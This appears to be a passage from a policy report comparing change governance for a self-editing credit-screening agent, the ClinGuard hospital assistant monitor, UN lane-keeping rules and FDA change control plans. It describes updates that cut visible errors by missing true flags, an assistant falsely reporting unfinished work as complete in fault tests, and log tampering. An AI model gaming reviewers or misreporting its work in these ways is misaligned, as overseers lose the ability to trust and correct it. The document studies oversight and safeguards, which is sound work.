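One rejected candidate shows why the gate needs the second test. In this run, the regulator has changed how an owner's stake is calculated. Someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of the borrower now has an effective stake of 20%, below the 25% at which the agent must flag an owner. The old check uses only the 40% figure and raises a false alarm. The software first proposes to stop treating a formal designation, such as a sanctions listing, as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 cases that the agent should clear, this edit removes 287 false alarms and adds 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points, so it passes the first test. But the agent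 would now also clear designated owners with large stakes. As a result, the edit gives the wrong answer in 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases that the current version gets right, and the gate rejects it.

After 25 rejections, the software tries a primitive that calculates the effective stake. The gate admits this primitive, which cuts the false alarm rate by 26.3 percentage points and gets only 21 previously correct cases (0.31%) wrong.

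The log records both admitted and rejected candidates. Each entry gives the cause, the test result and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the harness before and after. It also contains the previous entry's hash, so deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain. All 540 logs from Akhtyamov's experiments, with 43,814 entries, passed this check. The log lets an examiner trace changes to the harness, but it does not guarantee that the agent would behave the same way again. If an outside company hosts the language model, that company can update the model while the harness stays the same. Akhtyamov lists this as a risk that the design does not address.

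### What the gate admitted and rejected

Akhtyamov tested the gate on a simulated stream of 23,000 screening alerts. After 70% of the alerts, the rule changed in one of three ways: the ownership threshold rose, some reasons for flagging an owner no longer counted, or the calculation of the stake changed. Each kind of change had three levels of severity, and each combination ran ten times with different random numbers, for 90 runs in total. The runs used no language model. A simple program applied the harness, with random errors in 2% of cases, and a random search picked candidates from a fixed list that included the correct repair.

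Simulated staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they saw all the false alarms but few of the owners the agent had wrongly cleared. Akhtyamov also ran a version that accepted any change reducing the errors staff could see, to measure the effect of the gate. In a third version, the gate used answers that were correct under the old rule.

| Across 90 runs | With the gate | Visible errors only | Gate using the old rule |
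|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 | 8,490 |
| Admitted | 144 | 550 | 0 |
| Rejected for too little improvement | 5,640 | 4,803 | 8,490 |
| Rejected for spoiling correct answers | 1,665 | Not tested | 0 |
| Harmful changes admitted | 0 | 309 | 0 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 | 0 |

Without the gate, the software often reduced false alarms by flagging fewer people, including people it should have flagged. In the medium-severity runs where some reasons for flagging no longer counted, it missed an average of 79.7% of the owners it should have flagged, compared with 1.8% with the gate. Both versions had a false alarm rate of 2.0%, so a lender tracking only false alarms would have considered the update successful.

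Akhtyamov's count of zero harmful changes is weaker evidence than it looks. Akhtyamov checked for harm on past cases that the gate had not used, but these came from the same stream and followed the same rule as the gate's cases, so a change that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other. The comparison with the version without a gate is more informative.

The version with the old rule rejected even the exactly correct repair 470 times, because a correct repair counts as a mistake under the old interpretation. A person therefore has to write the new rule as a program and use it to relabel the past cases, a job the design gives to the lender's compliance staff. If they write the rule wrongly, the gate will admit changes that implement the mistake.

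The gate's 0.5% tolerance is a safety threshold, and it was sometimes too strict. In the most severe version of the stake change, the gate rejected the correct repair 24 times, and five of the ten runs never recovered. Because the agent makes random errors, a correct repair that changes many answers will turn a few right ones wrong, and here those new errors exceeded 0.5%. The average false alarm rate stayed at 18.1%, compared with 2.1% for a perfect update. When Akhtyamov doubled the tolerance to 1%, all ten runs recovered. But no harmful change got through at either setting, so the experiment does not show how much protection a lender would lose by choosing 1%.

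A lender that wanted to make that adjustment would face the legal test again. The agent's changes arguably count as planned because the provider fixed the limits in advance, and the tolerance is one of those limits. The provider would have to include a range of tolerances in its original assessment or consider whether the new value requires a new assessment.

### What an examiner would receive

Akhtyamov maps the design to the AI Act, and presents the mapping as a design argument that no regulator has reviewed.

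| Duty | Mechanism | What an examiner receives | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned changes, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | Only the harness changes, using a fixed set of edits and a fixed library | The permitted edits, the library and the gate's formula | Built; the code enforces the limits |
| Record-keeping, Article 12 | The gate logs each decision before deployment | A log of admitted and rejected changes | Built; the logs passed their integrity check |
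| Accuracy and robustness, Article 15 | The gate limits new errors, and the system tracks missed flags | A test result for each candidate | Measured, but the test for harmful changes is weak |
| Tracing the model in use | A fingerprint identifies the fixed model | The model's fingerprint for each decision | Design only |
| Change management, Article 17 | Every change must pass through the gate | Records of rejected candidates | Measured, with reasons for rejection |
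| Human oversight, Article 14 | Compliance staff write the rule, and the system refers some matters to people | The rule version for each decision and records of referrals | Design only |
| Monitoring after release, Article 72 | The system tracks errors in reviewed decisions | Error rates over time | Built in simulation |
| Data governance and bias, Article 10 | None | None | A gap |

The last row is empty because the simulated cases include no protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin, a gap that Akhtyamov acknowledges. It could be serious for a lender, since the gate counts errors regardless of whom they affect. If a minority group accounts for 2% of the cases that the agent gets right, a change could make a quarter of that group's correct answers wrong and still pass the second test, because a quarter of 2% is 0.5%.

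The claim in the first row is plausible but stretches Article 43(4). Its exemption covers systems that continue to learn, and this design prevents the model from learning. A provider could argue that automatic changes to the harness are a form of learning, or rely on the general definition, which excludes planned changes. Both arguments are stronger for the prototype than for an agent in real use, because the prototype picks from a short list of edits that a provider could write out in full. A language model that wrote new instructions could produce changes that nobody had listed, and the provider would have fixed only the method of approving them.

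In the simulation, the log records the gate's own software account as the deployer of each change. It does not yet record a person accountable for the change. Akhtyamov lets the lender decide whether a person must approve changes first.

### Fixed rules and adjustable settings in a hospital

The credit agent's limits apply to software that edits itself. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) also places limits on the staff who adjust a system. ClinGuard, developed at Duke University, supervises an AI assistant that arranges hospital patients' transfers to skilled nursing facilities. The work involves assembling documents, checking insurance and following up with facilities. The assistant proposes each action, and a separate program, the sentinel, checks it against written rules. The sentinel can approve the proposal, return it for revision, block it or refer it to a person. Three of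 the paper's authors are inventors on a pending patent application for the methods.

ClinGuard has five fixed rules:

- The sentinel checks every action that would change something.
- Every claim must have a source.
- Unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval.
- The log records every verdict.
- Every workflow has a named owner and a route for referring problems to a person.

Changing one of these rules requires approval at the level of the institution's governance.

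Other settings can vary within a declared range, including confidence cut-offs, time limits, the risk level of each type of task and the staff role that reviews each type of exception. A safety and operations board approves these changes, and the software registry rejects any value outside the range. The board still needs to check how each change affects other settings. A task's risk level influences how strict its other thresholds are, so lowering that level could loosen several checks at once.

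Declared ranges could also help in the case of Schnurr's retailer. The vendor could assess its hiring tool at the highest and lowest permitted shortlist cut-offs, and at several points between them because a gap between demographic groups may not change steadily. If the retailer then chose a cut-off within that range, the vendor would have a good argument that the change was planned.

### Changing one threshold

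When a patient's structured records lack the information a rule needs, ClinGuard can use a program that reads the clinical notes to assess, for example, whether the patient's blood circulation is unstable. If the program's confidence is below 0.9, the sentinel treats the answer as unknown and does not approve the action on its own.

Suppose that doctors complain about unnecessary referrals, and the workflow's owner wants to lower the cut-off to 0.85, which is within the declared range. The change would go through these steps:

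1. The new setting runs in shadow mode, in which ClinGuard records its verdicts but carries out no actions.
2. The hospital collects a few hundred cases from that workflow and unit.
3. Clinicians who did not write the workflow review a sample that contains extra cases near the cut-off. If they disagree, the hospital keeps a record of it as a sign that the rule is unclear.
4. The owner weighs unnecessary referrals against missed problems, chooses a value and records the reason.
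5. The software reruns stored cases under the new setting. Staff review any action that it newly blocks, and a named person must approve any that it newly allows.
6. The safety and operations board approves the change, and the new setting goes into use.
7. The hospital monitors signs of alert fatigue, such as how often staff override the sentinel. If these pass a set limit, the threshold goes back to shadow mode. A new AI model, policy set or workflow also requires a fresh calibration.

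The registry keeps the value, the permitted range, the size of the reviewed sample, the reason, the approver and the date. An investigator could use this record to see who loosened a threshold and what they knew at the time. The sample is the weakest part of the evidence. If clinicians review 300 randomly chosen cases and find no missed emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues describe a few hundred cases as a working minimum but do not claim to have validated that number.

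Everyone who approves the change works within the institution. Wu and colleagues compare their approach to US change plans for medical devices, but a regulator reviews those plans in advance.

If replies go missing or the sentinel blocks a cluster of proposals, monitoring software can automatically limit what the assistant may do, with a target of acting within seconds. Loosening these limits takes longer because a governance committee reviews the results first.

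ClinGuard's log chains its entries with fingerprints, as the credit agent's does. Wu and colleagues point out that this does not stop an insider from deleting the latest entries, or from replacing both the log and the software that verifies it. They therefore require the hospital to regularly publish the latest fingerprint to an outside witness. A lender using Akhtyamov's design would be wise to do the same.

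### Tests in which ClinGuard approved nothing

Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on past hospital records and synthetic patients, not in live care. They first measured its speed with up to 32 simultaneous users. The checks typically took about a tenth of a second, which was less than 1% of the total time. Waiting for the language model took nearly all the rest.

They then inserted faults into the assistant's proposals by removing a required document, citing a nonexistent policy, skipping a step, using outdated patient information or reporting unfinished work as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the relevant check reacted to the altered proposal and not to the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on hospital records.

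The catch rate was at least 99% for four of the five types of fault. For missing documents, it was 56.5% with synthetic patients and 37% with hospital records. Neither set of records contained a screening form that ClinGuard requires before a transfer, so the check was often already reacting to the original proposal. Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the sentinel's own rules. The results show that the checks mostly work as written, but the test did not measure how many mistakes on a real ward would break one of those rules.

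In the speed test, ClinGuard approved none of the 674 transactions analysed, partly because screening forms, insurance records and contact details were missing. Refusing to proceed without them may well have been correct. But the test does not show whether ClinGuard can recognise when a proposal is ready to go ahead, or whether it would approve proposals equally often for different groups of patients. The team has also not yet calibrated the thresholds on a hospital's own data, so the procedure for changing them is still only a plan.

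### What a lender or hospital would still need

Akhtyamov has shown that, in a simulation with a short list of possible edits and correct labels, the gate can stop automatic updates from quietly weakening a screen. A lender would first need to repeat the experiment with real cases and a language model proposing the changes. It would also need to test credit decisions, because the Act's high-risk category concerns assessments of people's creditworthiness and the simulation covered only the screening of owners. The gate would need separate error limits for different groups of applicants, and a named person would have to be responsible for the changes it admits. To detect changes in a hosted model, the lender could regularly run a fixed set of test prompts, as Akhtyamov suggests.

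An EU lender would also need to show that the changes on its permitted list count as planned under the Act. US lenders have less guidance, because the model risk guidance that US bank regulators revised in April 2026 excludes AI agents. The regulators have said only that they will ask for information on how banks use them.

Wu and colleagues have shown that ClinGuard's checks are fast and catch most of the faults they were built to catch. A hospital could not yet use it to enter orders or send referrals through a commercial records system, because the connection exists only as a specification and the companies that sell those systems restrict such access. The hospital would also have to find out which required documents its own records contain, adapt the rules, rerun the fault tests on its own past cases and then try the system in shadow mode. Each rule and threshold would need an owner with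 time to review it. Staff would need a way to keep working during a failure, because ClinGuard authorises nothing when it cannot write to its log.

Duke plans a trial in which hospital units switch from their usual process to ClinGuard at randomly assigned times. Each unit would begin in shadow mode and then require a person to approve every action that reaches outside the hospital. The trial would measure how long it takes to place patients and how often staff redo work. It would compare these results across patients' languages and types of insurance.

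## Automated lane keeping, where the regulation sets the numbers

The law sets many of the thresholds for a car that drives itself along a motorway, whereas a lender or hospital using one of these prototypes would choose its own. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. The driver can attend to other things, as far as national traffic law allows, but must be ready to take over. The regulation sets distances, times and braking rates that a tester can measure, so for much of what the system does, the legal duty is already an engineering specification.

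The regulation has applied since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. Before selling a car with automated lane keeping, the manufacturer applies to a national approval authority and submits a representative vehicle and a file on the system's design. A testing body, called a technical service, runs the tests and inspects the manufacturer's approach to safety. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval.

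The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. This restriction makes numerical rules practical because it removes most of the situations a driver meets in a town. Even so, the regulation starts from a duty as open-ended as any in the AI Act. The system must be "free of unreasonable risks" and must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation then sets numbers for what the system must achieve in particular situations.

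### Following distance and the cut-in rule

At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead equal to its own speed multiplied by a time gap. For cars, the gap grows from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 50 km/h (13.89 m/s) it is 1.5 seconds, so a car must stay at least 20.8 metres behind. A heavy lorry at the same speed needs 2.2 seconds, or 30.6 metres. Above 60 km/h, the regulation gives no figures and refers to the country's traffic rules.

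The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, and to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. The most exact rule deals with another vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. It uses the time to collision, which is the distance between the two vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. The system must avoid the collision when

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

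where v is the speed difference in metres per second. The time counts from the moment when the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a car doing 64 km/h moves in front of it. The speed difference is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, so the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The system must avoid a collision if the other car leaves 12 metres, but the formula no longer requires that if it leaves 11.

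The formula follows from simple mechanics. If a car does nothing for a delay t and then brakes at a constant rate a until it matches the speed of the car in front, the gap shrinks by vt + v²/(2a). Dividing by v gives the time to collision it needs, t + v/(2a). The rule therefore assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by steady braking at 6 m/s². In the example, the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during the delay and 8.3 metres during braking. The 0.35 seconds must also cover the time real brakes take to build up force.

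| Speed difference | Time to collision above which the system must avoid a crash | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

The rule has two further conditions. The other vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reaches the reference point, giving the system time to notice it. The other vehicle must also hold a steady speed after that, so the formula does not apply if its driver cuts in and then brakes.

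The formula does not adjust for slippery roads. If the tyres allowed braking at only 4 m/s², the car in the example would need 1.6 seconds. With a gap of only 11.8 metres, it would hit the other car at a speed difference of about 21 km/h. A separate paragraph requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather. A slower car closes on others less quickly, so a manufacturer could meet both rules by making the system slow down early in rain.

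The manufacturer still has some obligations for a cut-in at 11 metres. Where no specific rule applies, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation offers mathematical models of such a driver, but only as guidance, so the technical service must judge whether the system meets this standard.

### Handing control back to the driver

When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the problem is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough that the car could still stop in time if the driver did not respond. If the problem is unexpected, such as missing lane markings, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

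The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and it must escalate within 4 seconds. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop with the hazard lights on. This may not start until 10 seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it may start at once. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It must stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder if it can change lanes. Once stopped, it may not move off again without the driver, who must restart the car before using the system again.

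The system must also check that a driver is present and available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the system must issue a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. To count as available, the driver must have shown at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or moving their head, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the system gives a warning and must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds of the warning's start.

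If a driver falls asleep and the manufacturer has used the longest intervals allowed, 30 seconds can pass before the warning, another 15 before the demand and at least 10 more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. The system is still controlling the car during this time, but it may have issued the demand because of something ahead. The paragraph on the stop sets no maximum for the final wait.

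Manufacturers still choose some thresholds themselves, such as how hard and for how long a driver must turn the wheel to override the system. The regulation requires only a "reasonable threshold" that prevents accidental override, so a buyer cannot look up the override force as they can the cut-in formula. The manufacturer must justify its choice of threshold to the technical service.

### What the recorder can show

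Every car with the system must carry a data recorder, and the system may not switch on unless the recorder is working. The recorder logs when the system turns on or off, each transition demand and the reason for it, emergency manoeuvres, automatic stops, severe failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date, a time and a link to the software version in use. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and resist tampering, and investigators must be able to read them through a standard port. National law governs who can access the data.

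An investigator could use these entries to establish whether the person or the system was driving and whether the driver ignored a request to take over. Establishing whether the system broke the cut-in rule would require other evidence, such as the car's separate crash recorder or camera footage, because the required data do not include the other vehicle's speed or distance. The clock also need only be accurate to within a second, while the rule depends on fractions of a second.

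In September 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, and that establishing liability was a possible use but not the primary goal.

### Raising the limit from 60 to 130 km/h

A manufacturer that changes an approved vehicle type must notify the authority that approved it. The authority then decides whether to update the paperwork, order more tests or require a new approval, whereas under the AI Act the provider first judges whether a change is substantial. Neither the manufacturer nor the authority can change a number in the lane-keeping regulation itself, because that requires an international vote.

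The first version of the regulation limited the system to 60 km/h, which made it useful mainly in traffic jams. Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the regulation came into force. According to the working party's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), experts from eleven delegations, including China, France, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, were broadly in favour. Switzerland opposed the increase because it was already revising its traffic rules on the assumption of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it either, citing the priorities governments had already agreed for work on automation.

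A special interest group then took up the details. In February 2021 the French expert, who supported the work, warned that the group had not discussed speeds, braking rates or tyres. Braking performance can change when owners replace their tyres, sometimes with winter tyres. By that autumn the group was reporting on following distances, detection ranges, wrong-way drivers, pedestrians and how to avoid a wave of braking that grows as it passes down a line of cars. It had also added a new reference model of driver performance.

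The evidence in these reports consists of engineering arguments. They mention no crash data from cars using the system in traffic, and there could hardly have been any when Germany made its proposal.

The working party adopted the text in May 2022, and its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted it in June. Only countries in the 1958 agreement, under which the regulation exists, could vote, so the United States could argue its position but had no vote. According to the Council of the EU (2022), adoption at that session required a qualified majority of the parties present and voting. The higher limit took effect on 4 January 2023, about 27 months after Germany's proposal.

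Under the amendment, a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an automatic stop, so that it does not have to stop in a fast lane when it could reach a safer place. The minimum forward detection range also rises, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 150 metres at 130 km/h. These figures assume braking at 5 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or roughly half a second, for the system to react. At 60 km/h it has just over a second. Harder braking would leave more time in both cases.

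The regulation also sets fewer numerical requirements at higher speeds. Up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. Above that speed, it only needs strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. The table of following distances also stops at 60 km/h.

Outsiders could follow the change and object to it. In *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), FEMA, a federation of motorcyclists' associations, called for motorcycle safety to have the highest priority when automated cars change lanes at speed. In 2025 the World Forum's members limited ordinary automated lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025).

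### Newer rules built on a safety case

Changing one speed limit and the rules around it took more than two years, and that was for motorways alone. A driverless taxi in a city meets cyclists, roadworks, double-parked vans and police officers directing traffic, and nobody could write a formula for each. The newer UN rules on automated driving systems therefore make comparison with a human driver the central requirement. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation No. 157 uses the same comparison, but only for situations where it sets no number.

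The manufacturer has to show that it meets this standard in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also have a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life, and auditors examine these procedures. After the vehicles go on sale, it must monitor them and report on their safety. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

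The World Forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, but they do not yet bind manufacturers. They exist in two versions, because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements:

- **The UN Regulation**, due to become No. 185, falls under the 1958 agreement. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object or choose not to apply it from that date.
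- **The Global Technical Regulation**, No. 26, falls under the 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a text into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons.

China's representative told the working party in January 2026 that the country's national standard builds on the draft global text and adds more specific provisions. China published the standard on 30 July, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

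### Checkable numbers or a broader argument

A consumer group that doubted a manufacturer's compliance with the cut-in rule could buy the car, hire a test track and drive a dummy vehicle into the car's path at a measured distance. The group would not need access to the software or help from the manufacturer. The result would be hard to dispute, but it would cover only one kind of event under stated conditions. A manufacturer could also tune its system to pass at 1.18 seconds and do little to improve performance at 1.1 seconds.

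A safety case can cover that gap, along with situations that the drafters of a regulation never considered. Its weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the claims and supplies most of the evidence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its system causes at most one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. To support that claim at 95% confidence, test cars would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a serious injury. Few manufacturers could drive that far before launch, so the argument would depend heavily on simulation, and the authority would have to decide whether the simulation resembles real traffic closely enough.

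Much therefore depends on the people who assess the safety case. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country that doubts a foreign approval can repeat the test if the rule is numerical, but if the approval rests on a safety case, it has to trust the foreign authority's judgement or build up the expertise to review the argument itself.

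Carmakers have reservations too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, told NHTSA that requirements must be clear and objective, that several of the new concepts were "overly vague", and that there were risks to confidential business information. The complaint about vagueness is fair, since a company needs to know what will satisfy an authority before it spends years on a design. But the more of a safety case a company keeps confidential, the less the public, or anyone else outside the approval process, can check.

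Definitions can change what the manufacturer has to prove. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a system may encounter. Some experts asked whether the wider definition would require cars to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision until after the June vote.

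The move to safety cases also changes who controls the thresholds. Under Regulation No. 157, replacing 6 m/s² with 5 m/s² in the cut-in formula would require a public proposal and a vote. Under the newer rules, a manufacturer could make its system brake less sharply through its own safety management system, subject to audit and any required approval. Manufacturers could correct faults sooner this way, but motorcyclists would have no session report or draft through which to follow and oppose a change.

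A safety case can be combined with fixed numerical requirements. A city taxi needs a safety case because no list of numbers could cover all the situations it meets, but a safety case for motorway driving could still include the cut-in formula as a minimum that the manufacturer may exceed but may not argue for lowering. The drafting group could add such minimums, since it is preparing guidance on interpreting the rules and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, expects to propose at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029. By then, reports from vehicles in use should show which situations cause the most harm and therefore should have their own numerical minimums.

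## Medical devices whose changes are approved in advance

The newer vehicle rules would let a manufacturer adjust its system through its own procedures, subject to audit and any required approval. US medical device law takes a different approach, which suits software that the manufacturer expects to keep improving. The manufacturer lists the changes it plans to make and the tests each must pass, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews this predetermined change control plan along with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any listed change that passes its tests without asking FDA again.

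### When a change needs a new submission

Medical devices that need FDA authorisation reach the US market by one of three routes. Under a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

Later changes can require another submission. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer of a 510(k) device must submit again before a major change to the intended use, or before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers, with some exceptions, any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic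 model on new scans can easily count as such a change, because retraining is meant to alter the model's answers.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on EU device law, notes that the paperwork and cost of having updates reassessed often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

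FDA proposed change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, which applies to all kinds of device, a change that is consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission. FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements and a duty to give notice if the changed device does not work as intended. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot rely on them to fix an inadequate product.

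### What goes into a plan

FDA reissued its guidance on plans for AI devices on 18 August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The current edition (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The guidance is not binding, and plans are optional.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach. It states whether people or software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

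The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates, including how the manufacturer will tell users about a change and monitor the device afterwards. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals.

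The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of unintended bias. For each change, it compares the modified device to the unmodified one. It also considers what would happen if the manufacturer made all the changes.

In slides presenting the guidance to industry, FDA officials Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) recommend a table that links each planned change to the methods for its data, retraining, testing and release. A reviewer can look up any planned change in the table and find the test that governs it. The AI Act's high-risk duties lack this kind of mapping.

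Paulsen and colleagues describe three types of change that may be suitable:

- better performance after retraining on new data of the same kind
- new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner
- certain changes in use, such as authorisation for a particular subgroup of the original patients once the manufacturer has enough data on them

Each planned change must be specific enough to test, keep the device within its intended use, and maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness. Software may make the changes automatically, but *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning or for replacing the model at will. The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes fixed in advance, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's plan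 as the most developed model for applying it.

### When a change fails or falls outside the plan

Paulsen and colleagues give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows the manufacturer to speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test doesn't flag. A retrained version processes images 20% faster and performs as well as the original, so the manufacturer can release it and record the change. The manufacturer also wants a version for use with a different dose of the drug, which needs a submission because the plan doesn't mention it.

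FDA officials explained in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that a change on the list is not consistent with the plan if it fails its test. The manufacturer must then follow the ordinary rules, which in most cases will mean a new submission. It can also keep the old version in use while it works on a better one. Releasing a change without a required submission breaks federal law, and the device counts as adulterated and misbranded.

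A manufacturer that wants to lower a pass mark in its plan must generally go back to the FDA, because the plan determines which changes it may later make to the device. Some manufacturers can use a shorter form of 510(k) if well-established methods exist to evaluate the change. In the ClinGuard prototype, by contrast, a hospital's own board would approve a new threshold within the declared range.

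Each plan belongs to the version of the device that FDA authorised with it. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, its new submission must cover the changed device and establish the plan again. When FDA and a manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, FDA may authorise the device without one.

### An invented example with a 90% pass mark

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company and its figures are invented. Its plan allows retraining on new X-rays if the lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity, calculated by the Wilson method, is at least 90%. If the software detects a share p of n test cases, the bound is

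L = [p + z²/(2n) − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. The bound is always below the observed share, and the gap shrinks as the number of cases grows.

| Cases detected | Observed sensitivity | Lower bound | Release under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 of 300 | 95.0% | 91.9% | Yes |
| 281 of 300 | 93.7% | 90.3% | Yes, the lowest passing result |
| 276 of 300 | 92.0% | 88.4% | No |
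| 920 of 1,000 | 92.0% | 90.2% | Yes |

The update that detects 276 of 300 cases scores 92%, but it fails because 300 cases are too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 90%. A score of 92% on 1,000 cases would pass. The plan therefore has to set the number of test cases beforehand, or the company could keep adding cases until a disappointing update passed.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. An update whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 2% chance of passing the 300-case test by luck. If the company tried ten such updates, each on its own 300 cases, there would be about a one in six chance that at least one passed. If it reused the same 300 cases, developers who saw the results could adjust the model to suit those cases. A careful protocol would limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each.

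The plan must also set a minimum specificity, because software that flagged every X-ray would detect all 300 cases and have a lower bound of 98.7% for sensitivity. FDA does not see the result for each update before release, so it must establish in its one review that 90% is high enough, that the test cases resemble real patients and that the company cannot pass by luck or by flagging everyone.

### A lung-scan device and its first planned update

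Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, reads CT scans of people with suspected interstitial lung disease, a group of more than 200 conditions. It looks for one of them, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which progressively scars the lungs. It outputs either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", which doctors consider alongside other evidence before deciding on invasive tests.

FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 with reservations, which its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* sets out in detail. In a test on 300 past cases, 83 of them IPF, the software had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 87%. An expert panel that reviewed the same patients' charts had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 96%. Imvaria compared the software's sensitivity with the panel's, but its specificity with a fixed 80%. FDA objected that these choices favoured the device in both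 comparisons, but still found a "small probable benefit". The scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment, so FDA required a further study after release.

Imvaria applied for the change control plan later, on 30 June 2025, and FDA cleared it 130 days after that, on 7 November. The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data and extra inputs other than images. The public summary attached to the clearance letter from FDA (2025) gives the reason for each change, its benefits and risks, and a general description of the tests. An updated version must be at least "non-inferior", meaning it may be somewhat worse but only within a set margin, which the summary does not give.

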